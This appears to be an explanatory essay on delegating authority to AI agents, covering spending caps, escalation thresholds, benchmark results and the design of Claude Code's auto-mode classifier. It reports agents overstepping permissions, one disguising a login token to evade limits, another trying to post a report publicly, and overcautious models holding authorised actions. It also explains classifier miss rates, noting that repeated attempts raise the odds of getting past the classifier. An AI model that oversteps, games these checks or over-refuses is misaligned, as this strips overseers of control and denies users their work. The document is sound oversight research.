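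If the theory is right, governments with more market power should have lower caps and use the escape clause more. Data from 114 countries fit this. Beshkar and Bond measure market power in two ways. A government is 14 to 30 percentage points less likely, depending on the measure, to have room below its cap on products where its country has a great deal of market power than on products where it has very little. The chance that it has used the escape clause rises from 0.2% to 0.7% on one measure and from 0.05% to 1% on the other.

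The data can't show that negotiators had these reasons. Bargaining strength also seems to matter, since countries that joined the WTO after its founding have less room below their caps. And escapes are so rare that the evidence about them comes from a small share of products. Even so, the pattern suggests negotiators gave less discretion to governments that lean more strongly, in line with the theory.

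### Unknown probabilities and an unknown lean

Setting the cap at $750 requires knowing how often outages of each size occur, and a shop with a new website may not know this. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss, whatever the probabilities turn out to be.

They find that no fixed rule does better than both full discretion and a single fixed action. If the lean is at most half the range, full discretion is as good as any fixed rule. If the lean is larger, the senior authority should fix the action at the middle of the range. This is because any fixed rule that lets the delegate respond to events must allow an action that is exactly what the delegate wants in some case, and in that case it misses the senior authority's preferred action by the full lean. The shop can still keep its $750 cap, because the largest error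 is $250 with or without it.

Choosing the rule at random can reduce the worst-case loss. He and colleagues give an example with a lean of half the range, or $500 for the shop. The agent must spend $250 with probability 1/3 and may choose any amount from $500 to $1,000 with probability 2/3. The strict rule does badly in large outages and the loose rule does badly in small ones, so mixing them lowers the worst expected loss from 0.25 to 0.1875.

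The best random rule always offers a low default amount, forbids a range just above it, and sometimes lets the agent choose from a higher range with random limits. For a lean of $500, the default is $408 and the agent may never spend between $408 and $592. The forbidden range keeps the agent at the default in small outages, when it would otherwise spend slightly more. The worst expected loss falls to 0.166.

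For a lean of $250, the best random rule improves the worst case only from 0.0625 to 0.0594, which hardly justifies a permission that changes at random. Halac and Yared raise another difficulty in discussing random checks, which is that outsiders can easily see whether a check took place but not whether the senior authority used the promised probability.

The shop may also be unsure how large the lean is. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) finds that when an AI's lean varies, the squared distance between the cap and the highest need should equal the average squared lean. If the agent's lean is equally likely to be $100 or $400, the best cap is about $708. This is lower than the best cap for a lean known to be $250, which is $750, because large leans do disproportionate harm. The uncertainty raises the expected loss from 0.0625 to 0.085 with full discretion, but only from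 0.0417 to 0.0468 with the best cap, because the cap limits what an agent with a large lean can do.

He and colleagues are more cautious. If the senior authority knows only the largest possible lean, they recommend designing the rule as if the delegate had that lean. A plain cap based on this approach would be $600, with an expected loss of 0.0507 if the two leans are equally likely. By accepting the extra loss, the shop protects itself in case it has misjudged how likely the large lean is.

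Testing the agent could narrow the range. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) studies a firm that can commission research into how far an expert's wishes are likely to differ from its own. If the firm commits to a rule for acting on the expert's advice, the most useful finding is that the conflict is large, because the firm then knows to take discretion away. A cap already handles small conflicts well. In the paper's model, the research also changes what the expert wants, which a test of an agent normally would not. Even so, the shop might do best to check for a very large lean before it tries to measure a small one precisely.

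### Where AI agents do not fit

Nobody has a value of b for a commercial agent. The published tests count how often agents overstep, not by how much, so the shop can't use a rate such as 19.2% to set a cap. The shop could estimate the lean itself by testing the agent on past outages, where the spending needed is now known, and averaging the overspending. The estimate would be misleading if the agent behaved differently in tests than in real outages. A lean can also change direction between tasks, so the same agent might give up too early on a dull task and go too far on an urgent one.

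The economic model also assumes that the delegate knows θ. An agent that misreads the error log may spend the wrong amount even if it has no lean. If its estimates are typically off by $150 in either direction, full discretion with a lean of $250 has an expected loss of 0.085, slightly worse than fixing spending at $500. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) separates these two sources of loss. It finds that being willing to delegate every possible decision requires complete trust in the agent's beliefs when the agent shares its user's values, and near-perfect alignment when it doesn't. The shop can delegate one decision under a cap with much less trust and alignment than that.

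A delegate that leans one way still partly agrees with the senior authority, since both want to spend more in a bigger outage. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers an AI that wants either to help its designer or to do harm, when the designer cannot tell which. Under the $750 cap, a harmful agent would spend $750 when the shop needs little and nothing when it needs a lot, for an expected loss of 0.44. If the chance that the agent is harmful is above about 10%, the shop should fix spending at $500 instead of relying on the cap. The cap prevents only overspending, so the shop would also need a minimum.

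Imperfect checks weaken the escape clause. Suppose an agent needs $650 and wants $900, but its cap is $750. If it claims to need $900 and the check misses the lie, it gets $900. If the shop only refuses a false claim when it catches one, the agent can still spend $750 and has lost nothing, so it gains from lying unless the check never fails. If the shop instead cuts the agent's spending to $500, catching one lie in three is enough to make every false claim unprofitable.

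*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) studies group decisions in which each person's claim carries some weight and checks sometimes fail, confirming whatever the person claimed. The best rule then has to limit the weight of even the most extreme claim. For the shop, this suggests capping spending even after a request has passed the check. Halac and Yared expect their results to hold despite small errors in checking. If checks were very inaccurate, a request would take effort but do little to verify the claim.

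A penalty also punishes honest mistakes. When a burst of automated tests misleads the agent, its claim to need $900 is wrong but not a lie, and cutting its spending won't help it read the log better. Deterrence also depends on the delegate working out the consequences of asking and acting on them. An agent that asks less often than it judges it should, as the models did in *DelegationBench*, may not respond to the penalty as the theory predicts. A cap enforced by software works regardless of how the agent reasons.

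Finally, many actions don't lie on one scale. The number of servers to rent does, but there is no numerical scale for comparing undoing a release, deleting a table and emailing customers. The shop can set separate caps on quantities such as the number of records changed or customers contacted. For actions without a natural quantity, it can limit how often the agent takes them.

Such a limit can be effective because it links decisions. If the shop gave the agent $6,000 for twelve outages, and the agent knew all twelve needs in advance, overspending on one outage would leave it short on another. It would do best to overspend or underspend equally on all of them, so the budget would cancel most of the effect of its lean. The expected loss per outage would fall to about 0.007 without any checks.

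This works only if the shop knows that outages need $500 on average. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) shows that when the senior authority knows nothing about how often cases arise or how they are related, it gains nothing by linking decisions and can treat each one separately, at least when both sides' preferences have a similar form across decisions. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Frankel, in which a combined limit on several decisions helps because the senior authority knows the probabilities.

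The same idea could apply to the shop's rollbacks. In the earlier example, the condition held on 20 of 1,000 occasions, but the agent judged that it held on 68. A limit of 20 rollbacks would push the agent to save them for the clearest cases. But outages happen one at a time, and an agent that had used its twentieth rollback on a false alarm would have none left for a real emergency.

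## When to ask: setting the escalation threshold

Even with a limit on the number of rollbacks, the agent must still decide which faults justify one. Suppose the shop extends the permission to office hours, when the engineer is at her desk. The agent may then undo a release by itself if it is sure enough that the release caused the fault, and otherwise must ask her. A question takes about $20 of her time, and undoing the wrong release costs the shop $400.

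Let p be the agent's chance of being right. Acting has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of an error, while asking costs the same whatever p is. The agent should therefore ask when

$$p < 1 - \frac{\text{cost of asking}}{\text{cost of an error}}.$$

In the shop example, asking costs $20 and a wrong action costs $400. Since 20 ÷ 400 is 5%, the agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 95%. At 90%, acting has an expected loss of $40, twice the cost of asking. At 98%, the expected loss is $8, so the agent should act. DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold does as well, provided the agent estimates its chances accurately.

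An agent that overestimates its chances of being right by ten points thinks it has reached the 95% threshold when its true chance is 85%, so it acts at an expected loss of $60 when asking would have cost $20. An agent that underestimates its chances by ten points always asks, even when its true chance is 100%, but this never wastes more than $20. If the true chances are spread evenly between 85% and 100%, overconfidence costs the shop four times as much as underconfidence of the same size. The shop can't correct for the overconfidence by adding ten points to the threshold, because that would raise it to 105%, which no estimate can reach.

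### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The formula comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to misreading a character, rejecting it and reading it correctly, then looked for the system with the lowest total risk. In 1970 he worked out how errors trade off against rejections, and the result became known as Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it in nearly the form above, with the penalty for rejection as a fraction of the penalty for an error, and lets the rejection penalty vary from case to case. The shop could likewise set a higher penalty for a question at midnight than at noon.

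The agent's estimate of its chance of being right must be accurate near the threshold, but elsewhere it only has to fall on the correct side. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, once the chance is known to be above 80%, it doesn't matter whether it is 88% or 96%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the shop's agent is reliable about payment faults but overconfident about database faults, its threshold for acting on database faults should be higher.

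Chow's rule includes the cost of rejection, and research on learning to defer adds the chance that the person who takes over will be wrong. If the engineer picks the wrong release 3% of the time, asking her costs $20 plus an expected $12 for her mistakes, and the threshold falls to 92%. In the image-recognition experiments of *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), a classifier trained with an earlier method learned never to defer. It had stopped making mistakes on its training images while the expert still made some, so deferring always looked worse. An agent trained on old outages until it diagnoses them all correctly could also learn never to escalate.

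More recent work also lets the system choose whom to ask and what to show them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) includes a fee for each expert and each piece of information. The shop's agent might have to choose between the engineer on call and a database specialist, and decide whether the payment company's records are worth buying for either of them.

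### The thresholds models already have

DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether readers had judged a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each case came with a clue and its accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction in reply to one message, then chose in reply to a second whether to implement that prediction or escalate to a human.

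All the models escalated less when the clue was more accurate. DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, which on the fitted line would escalate more than half the time even if the clue were always right. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points higher than the larger GPT-5-mini's.

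Nobody had told the models what an error would cost, so none of these thresholds was wrong. A threshold of 53% is right if an error costs about twice as much as asking, and 91% is right if it costs eleven times as much. In the shop, an error costs twenty times as much as asking. An agent that acted there at 53% would have an expected loss of $188, while asking the engineer would cost $20.

To estimate how accurate each model believed itself to be, DiSorbo and Ju removed the clue, measured how often the model escalated, and found the accuracy at which it had escalated equally often with the clue. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method is indirect because it assumes that a model escalates equally often whenever it is equally confident. The escalation rates were also noisy.

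Average calibration can also hide large errors in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one loan condition and overestimated it by 27 points in one condition with toxic comments.

DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move the threshold to 75%, the right level when an error is four times as bad as asking. They told two of the models how bad each outcome was, let them reason at greater length, or did both, and counted how often each model chose the better option by that measure.

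| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs did almost nothing for Qwen unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, so it acted too often. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so the differences are less precise than reported. Even so, the shop could state its two costs in one sentence of the permission, and a model that reasons before it acts will probably make better use of them.

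Fine-tuning worked better still. DiSorbo and Ju used worked answers to train Qwen to read the accuracy from the clue, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of asking. The trained model chose correctly in about 100% of cases, including the film ratings, which it had not been trained on.

Without the clue, the share fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. When an error was fifty times as bad as asking, the made-up figure hardly mattered, because the model should nearly always escalate. When an error was only four times as bad, the figure mattered a great deal, and the model was right in only 48 to 68% of cases. Fine-tuning had taught it to apply a threshold, not to judge its own accuracy, and nobody will tell the shop's agent its accuracy during an outage.

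The shop can produce something similar from its records. If the agent has blamed a release for 200 past faults and was right about 170 of them, management can tell it that its accuracy is 85%, ideally with separate figures for each kind of fault. Having more records helps in setting the threshold. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies an automated judge that accepts its own verdict when confident and otherwise passes the case to GPT-6. In a simulation, setting the threshold with 384 labelled cases instead of 96 cut the median escalation rate from 32% to 13% and the risk of error from 5.2% to 2.9%. However, no threshold catches errors the judge makes with high confidence.

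An agent can also get past a threshold by trying repeatedly. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), an AI drafts an answer, a verifier scores it, and the AI may try again a set number of times before the task goes to an expert. Allowing more attempts can raise the share of tasks that never reach the expert, but it doesn't guarantee better answers. Each extra attempt is another chance for an error to get through, as when the shop's agent holds several permissions for the same action.

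### Delay, permanent damage and repeated mistakes

The $20 covers the engineer's time but not the sales the shop loses while it waits for her. If a broken checkout loses $10 a minute and she takes 12 minutes to answer, asking costs $140. A wrong rollback leaves the fault in place, so the shop still has to wait for her, which brings the cost of the error to $520. The threshold falls to 1 − 140/520, or about 73%. If she takes an hour, the threshold falls to 38%.

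The same logic applies to the shop's original permission for nights. The longer nobody answers, the more harm waiting does, so the agent should act on weaker evidence that the release is to blame. The threshold never reaches zero in this calculation, because acting gains nothing if the release is certainly not to blame.

An agent needs more confidence to act without asking when nobody can undo an error. If deleting the wrong table costs $20,000, the agent needs to be 99.9% sure, and still 97% sure if asking means an hour's wait. The 99.9% threshold is hard to apply because the shop would need about 3,000 deletions in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that the agent is wrong less than once in a thousand times. It is simpler to require the agent always to ask before such actions.

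In *DelegationBench*, models chose to take an action less often when it was irreversible, with drops of 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because about half of the pairs of scenarios that varied reversibility or the stakes also differed in some other way.

The agent also has to ask before it takes a step it can't undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some cancelled first, found no suitable seat and then reported the problem, which left the traveller without a flight. The test has 263 pairs of tasks, and the agent should act in one version of each pair and hold back in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

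The threshold is also higher when one question can keep many agents from making the same mistake. Suppose ten shops run the same agent, and a faulty update to their shared payment software gives them all the same misleading log. One $20 question to an engineer would settle the matter for all ten, while a shared misreading would cost $4,000 in total. The threshold is then 1 − 20/4,000, or 99.5%. If the ten agents faced unrelated faults and each had to ask separately, the costs of asking and of errors would both rise tenfold, so the threshold would stay at 95%.

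Several agents may also compete for one person's time. If a question to the engineer delays another agent's answer by three minutes, and each minute of delay costs $10, asking costs $50 instead of $20 and the threshold falls to 87.5%. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack a piece of information and can search for it, ask a shared human or continue with other work. The paper proves that no priority score based on one task alone can always pick the right question to answer first.

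In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in old records. Task B's agent has a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the human should answer A's agent. If a third task arrives that only the human can resolve, she should answer B's agent instead, because A's agent will probably find the answer without her, leaving her free for the third task.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it loses less by waiting for an answer. A purchasing agent that still has to calculate delivery costs should ask about the deadline immediately, but one with nothing left to do might search old orders first. In 864 cases simulated by Wang and colleagues, a policy that accounted for delays to other tasks had average costs 18 to 31% lower than three standard rules for deciding when to ask. The simulations assume that the human always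 answers correctly and that a central controller knows every probability, so the gain should be smaller in practice.

### Doubt and lack of authority

A more basic limit of the threshold is that being right about a repair doesn't give the agent permission to carry it out. Suppose the agent is 99.95% sure that deleting the damaged table will restore the checkout. This is above the 99.9% threshold, so by the formula it should act, but the shop has reserved deletions for people.

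*DelegationBench* treats missing information and missing permission as separate reasons to ask. If two files are named final_report.pdf, an agent may need to ask which one the user means. Even when it knows every relevant fact, it may still lack permission to delete a file permanently. An agent therefore needs to check that it has both the information and the permission before it acts.

| | Sure enough to act | Not sure enough |
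|---|---|---|
| The permission covers the action | Act | Ask for the missing fact |
| The permission does not cover it | Ask for permission | Ask for both |

What counts as an answer depends on why the agent is asking. An agent unsure of a fact may find it in the records and drop the question, as the agents in Wang and colleagues' model do, but an agent that lacks authority can't gain it by learning more about the fault. *DelegationBench* also replied to the models' questions with a plain "Yes, go ahead with that action." The models then took the action 97.5% of the time after a simple request for permission, 75% after a question that also requested information, and 33% after a question about timing. The shop's agent should therefore state whether it needs approval, a fact or both.

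The agent could try to combine the tests by estimating the chance that the engineer would approve. This is reasonable when a request is vague. If she has asked the agent to "tidy up the failed orders", it has to interpret whether she meant to include last year's orders, and it can compare the chance that she did with a threshold. Armesto and Kolb's rule works this way, since it compares the required confidence with the joint probability of four things, one of which is authority.

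The combined test doesn't work for reserved decisions, because an agent that is 99% sure of approval still hasn't received it. Asking also gives the engineer a chance to object for reasons the agent doesn't know about, such as a legal duty to keep the damaged table as evidence. And an overconfident agent could overestimate the chance that she would approve as easily as the chance that its diagnosis is right. The shop should first check whether the action is on the list of reserved decisions, without estimating any probabilities, and use the threshold only for actions that aren't on the list.

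Whether the engineer is out of reach is a question of fact, but the answer determines whether the agent has any authority. The agent with a 56% chance that both clauses of its night permission held was in doubt about its authority, even if it was 99% sure which release to undo. High confidence in the diagnosis can't make up for that doubt, which needs its own threshold based on the harm of acting without permission.

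### Whether agents ask too much or too little

Recent test results appear to conflict. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) find that agents ask far too little. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and let agents ask a simulated human for them. Models completed 75 to 89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24% when they had to decide what to ask.

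That drop exaggerates how badly the agents judged when to ask, because a task fails if even one gap remains. A typical task has four gaps, so an agent that asks about 60% of gaps will close all four only about 13% of the time. The share of gaps that agents asked about is a better measure, and it was still low, at 14 to 61% in the database tasks and 24 to 36% in programming. Training helped a smaller model ask better questions and complete more tasks.

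Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, find the opposite. Their 106 scenarios describe a workplace action just before an agent takes it, with all the evidence needed to decide. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning level, the models held 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed and allowed 1.0% of those they should have held. In one scenario, an agent is about to send 12,400 debt notices using a method that a legal check has found unlawful, and all 30 combinations held the action. In the matching scenario, the agent has a single notice to send, with signed confirmation that it is lawful and correct, but 24 of the 30 held that action too.

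Judging whether the models ask too often requires a price for each error as well as those percentages. At the shop's prices, needless holds cost an average of $5.62 per authorised action and missed holds cost $4 per unsafe action. These averages are close, so the result depends on how common unsafe actions are. If 93 of every 100 actions are authorised, needless holds cost about $523 and missed holds about $28, so the models are too cautious for this shop. Serdar and Mertayak set the correct answers themselves and acknowledge that their authorised scenarios may be harder than their unsafe ones.

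The findings differ partly because Trinh and colleagues' agents lacked facts and often didn't notice, while Serdar and Mertayak's models had the facts but distrusted the permission. The test format may also matter. Serdar and Mertayak's models only read about an action, and models in *DelegationBench* asked more often when judging an action than when doing the work. But agents can still be cautious when they act. Using simulated tools, *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of forbidden actions that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky.

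These models seem to rely too much on appearances. A rule that made the shop's agent more cautious about everything would probably lead it to ask about many authorised rollbacks, but would do little to help it notice missing facts. Yang and colleagues had more success with an added module that revises an agent's reasoning just before it acts, using the evidence gathered so far. On average across ten setups, the module increased completion of the risky-looking tasks by 18.2 percentage points and improved the blocking of forbidden actions by 5.4 points.

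The newest models ask more often, though not always about the right things. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% concerned something the user had left out and 53% concerned something the user had already stated. At $20 a question, the shop would spend more than half of its question budget on answers the agent already had.

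## Reserved decisions and the system that enforces them

The shop's agent may not delete data, spend more than $500 or change its own permissions without asking, however sure it is. Each reserved decision takes some of the engineer's time, and anything management forgets to reserve is left to the agent's judgement. Management therefore needs a way to choose which decisions to reserve, and a system that stops the agent when it reaches one.

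### Choosing what to reserve

Irreversible effects are the clearest case. An agent would have to be 99.9% sure before deleting a table whose loss costs $20,000, and the shop has no practical way to test whether the agent is that reliable. But whether an effect is irreversible depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Deleting a table loses only the orders placed since the last backup, which could be a minute's worth or a week's. Better backups would let the shop take some deletions off its list, but an email to 9,000 customers would stay on it because nobody can recall the email.

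Management should also reserve decisions that affect other people's property, because it can't grant authority it doesn't have. If the shop rents space on a shared server, its agent has to ask the engineer before touching a neighbour's files, and the engineer may have to ask the neighbour. The shop's own estimate of costs also leaves out the part of the loss from a mistake that the neighbour would bear. Anthropic's current rules for Claude Code include a test of ownership that software can apply. By default, the agent may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session, but the user has to name anything else before the agent may delete it.

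Sending data outside the shop's control belongs on the list too. Nobody can retrieve a copy once an outsider has it, and the shop may see no error when it leaves. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it anywhere. The shop's agent has to read customers' orders to find a fault, but it doesn't have to post them on a programming forum. An agent can go from reading data to sending it out while trying to finish its work. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

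Finally, a $500 limit is ineffective if the agent can raise it, and the agent may be able to do that without opening the list of permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists run computations. The agents may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because a settings file there could change what they are allowed to do.

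A conditional permission calls for a wider version of this rule. The shop's agent gains authority when the engineer doesn't answer, so it should have to ask before editing the rota, the pager settings or the error monitor. This matters even if the agent has no bad intentions, because it could accidentally make the engineer unreachable while tidying up old phone numbers, and would then have permission to act.

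A long list of reserved decisions has drawbacks, and some items can be removed. Anthropic's auto mode initially blocked agents from publishing code directly to a project's main branch, but now allows it by default. The change is reasonable where version control can restore the earlier code, but less so where the shop's website updates from the main branch within seconds.

### Effects and totals

Management is worried about losing any customer record that existed before the task began, and its rule could name that effect instead of the delete command. A ban on the command would not protect the shop's data, because an agent can also destroy records by overwriting a file, restoring an old backup over a newer one or shortening the time the system keeps its history. The ban would also stop the agent from removing a temporary file that it made a minute ago. *Rethinking Access Control* makes the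 same distinction between the tools an agent can call and the effects it has authority to produce.

Effects are harder to check than commands, because a program can instantly compare a command with a list but may not be able to predict what the command will do. The shop can often avoid having to predict by placing the limit where the effect happens. It can give the agent a database account that has no right to delete, a payment card with a $500 limit and a network connection that reaches only approved addresses. These limits hold however the command is worded. Some effects can't be limited this way. If the agent promises a customer a refund in an email, only someone who reads the email can tell.

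Limits on spending or deletion should count the total over a task. If the shop only forbids single purchases above $500, its agent can make twenty purchases of $499 and spend almost $10,000. This can happen without any intent to evade the limit, because agents ordinarily break work into small steps. An agent might rent sixty servers one at a time at $9 each, spending $540 in total without any single purchase coming near $500.

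The total should include what the agent has committed the shop to pay, since a server at $20 an hour costs $960 if left on for two days. Spending by any helper agents it starts has to count toward the same total. The software should also set the money aside before each purchase, because otherwise it could approve two simultaneous $300 purchases against the same $500. A total that resets with every task allows $500 per task, so a shop that gives its agent ten tasks a day also needs a daily limit.

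### The agent, a fixed rule or a second model

The agent usually knows the most about the situation because it has read the logs and the user's messages and worked out why the action would help. But if it also decides whether to act, it is judging its own proposal, and some agents have worked around limits they had plainly noticed, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it disguised a login token. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions influence what Claude tries to do, but only the software's rules change what Claude Code allows.

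A fixed rule in software applies the same way every time, whatever the agent argues, but it can block too much or miss what it should catch. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it, even a narrower one. In Anthropic's example, a ban on all commands for a cloud service also blocks a command that only lists stored files. Many such rules work by matching text, and Anthropic warns that a rule requiring the agent to ask before publishing code can miss the same operation written in another form.

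Text matching works particularly badly for consent. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) considers a program that looks for words such as "yes" or "confirm" before it lets an agent act. A user who tells the agent to go ahead and delete the test database, as they discussed, has clearly agreed without using either word. The program could also find a "yes" that answered a different question. A second model can interpret the whole sentence, but it will sometimes make mistakes.

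| Condition | The agent | A fixed rule | A second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task has cost less than $500 so far | May lose count | Reliable | Adds nothing |
| Two pages went unanswered | Knows, but may lean towards acting | Reliable if the pager reports to it | Needs the pager's record |
| The file existed before the task | Usually knows | Reliable with a log | Needs the log |
| The user's message covers this deletion | Can judge, but may lean towards acting | Cannot judge | Can judge, with errors |
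| The fault affects customers | Can judge from the logs | Can check only a substitute, such as failed payments | Can judge if it has the evidence |

For a reserved decision, the shop should use a fixed rule wherever software can measure the effect. A second model is more useful for questions of meaning, such as whether a request covers an action. The agent's own restraint still matters because it leaves fewer violations for the rule and the second model to catch.

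### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode uses all three enforcers in a set order, usually starting with fixed rules. The software looks for a rule that forbids the action, then one that requires asking the user, then one that allows it, and applies the first match. When a user turns on auto mode, the software suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any program, because commands allowed by those rules would skip the second model. In June 2026, Anthropic found that nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule.

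Actions that no rule settles go ahead without review if they only read information or edit files inside the project. Anthropic exempts these edits because reviewing routine edits would slow the work down and users can inspect them later through version control. Attempts to write to some files inside the project, including the version-control records and Claude's own settings, still go to the second model.

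The second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews nearly everything else, such as commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If the classifier flags one, it looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what an action would do. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the program. If the agent joins several commands together, the classifier treats them as one action. This applies the principle of reserving effects, although a model has to infer the effect and may get it wrong.

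The classifier then applies four sets of rules in order, which Anthropic sets out in its configuration guide:

1. Absolute denials block an action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending sensitive data outside the trusted area, and an organisation can add its own.
2. Ordinary block rules cover other dangerous actions. The launch version had more than twenty, in four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting things without good reason, and avoiding review or affecting other people.
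3. Exceptions allow harmless actions that a block rule would otherwise catch, such as installing software that the project already lists.
4. The user's intent can clear any ordinary block that remains, but only if the user has described the exact action.

Nothing can override an "absolute" denial once the classifier has recognised the action, but the classifier can fail to recognise it. For an action that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule, which blocks a matching command before it reaches the classifier.

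Suppose the shop's agent runs in Claude Code during an outage. It can read the error log and correct a setting in the project without review. If it tries to undo a release on the live site or delete the damaged table, the classifier will probably block it unless someone has asked for that specific step. If it tries to send the customer list to an outside address, no request can lift the block, so the engineer would have to leave auto mode or send the list herself.

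*Ajar* (2026), an outside comparison of several defences for AI agents, confirms that the user's words strongly affect auto mode's decisions. It tested auto mode by having the agent propose particular actions, and auto mode allowed every action that the user's own message told the agent to take. The classifier therefore does much more to restrain an agent that exceeds its instructions than to protect the shop from a bad instruction.

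Anthropic specifies that in auto mode, if a user tells Claude to wait for a review before publishing, the restriction lasts until the user lifts it, even if Claude judges that the condition has been met. This rule doesn't suit the shop's night permission, which exists because nobody is there to lift a restriction.

Management could instead write the night permission as one of the classifier's exceptions, which are in ordinary prose. But the classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands, so it couldn't tell whether anyone had answered the pager. Claude Code lets a separate program attach a note to a result, and the classifier can read that note. The shop could use such a program to report two unanswered pages, and the agent would no longer decide whether the engineer was out of reach.

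A restriction stated only in the conversation can also be lost. The classifier rereads it before each decision, but the software shortens long conversations and may drop the message that contained it. Anthropic again recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

A blocked agent must look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval, but an unattended run has no user to give it. The launch version ended such a run at that point. Under the current documentation, the agent keeps working without the blocked action, so for the shop at 3 a.m., the limit no longer stops an agent that keeps trying.

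Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. That suits a user who has gone to bed, but the classifier then has to catch some misunderstandings that a question would have cleared up.

### Why the classifier does not see the agent's reasoning

The classifier originally received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and now also receives the project's written instructions. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about its reasons, because an agent about to delete a table might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion earlier, and a classifier that read this could accept the claim. This could happen without any intent to deceive, since an overeager agent may have wrongly concluded that it had approval.

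Removing command results from the classifier's input protects it from prompt injection, because it never receives the page or file that contains the planted instructions. *Designing for Doubt* argues for a similar separation, in which a second model reads only the user's message and answers one narrow question about it.

Anthropic tested the classifier with different inputs. It did worse on a set of real overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the results of commands. With only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Giving it the proposed actions and the user's messages was a compromise between the two.

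This design leaves the classifier without facts that it sometimes needs. If a user asks to cancel "my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 417, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the owner or guessed. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the design helps the classifier resist planted instructions. It has since restored a few facts through software that the agent doesn't control. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for unsaved work and passes the result to the classifier.

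The separation also creates a problem when one agent gives work to another. The helper receives its instructions where a user's message normally goes, so everything it does looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It also reviews the helper's actions at the end, in case planted instructions redirected it.

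### Error rates and what 52 cases can support

Anthropic published error rates for the launch version on three sets of actions: 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which an agent was overeager, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
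| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage can only release actions that the quick stage has flagged, so it inevitably reduces false blocks and increases misses. This trade-off looks worthwhile for long tasks. If the classifier reviews 300 harmless actions, the quick stage alone would wrongly block about 25 of them, enough to reach the limit of 20 and call the user back. With both stages, the classifier would wrongly block about one.

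A 17% miss rate is more worrying when an agent keeps trying. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed at least once 43% of the time in three attempts and 98% of the time in twenty. Repeated attempts at the same action are probably not independent, since the classifier may recognise the same danger each time. Still, the risk from repeated attempts is why three blocks in a row should bring in a person, and why it matters that an unattended run now continues.

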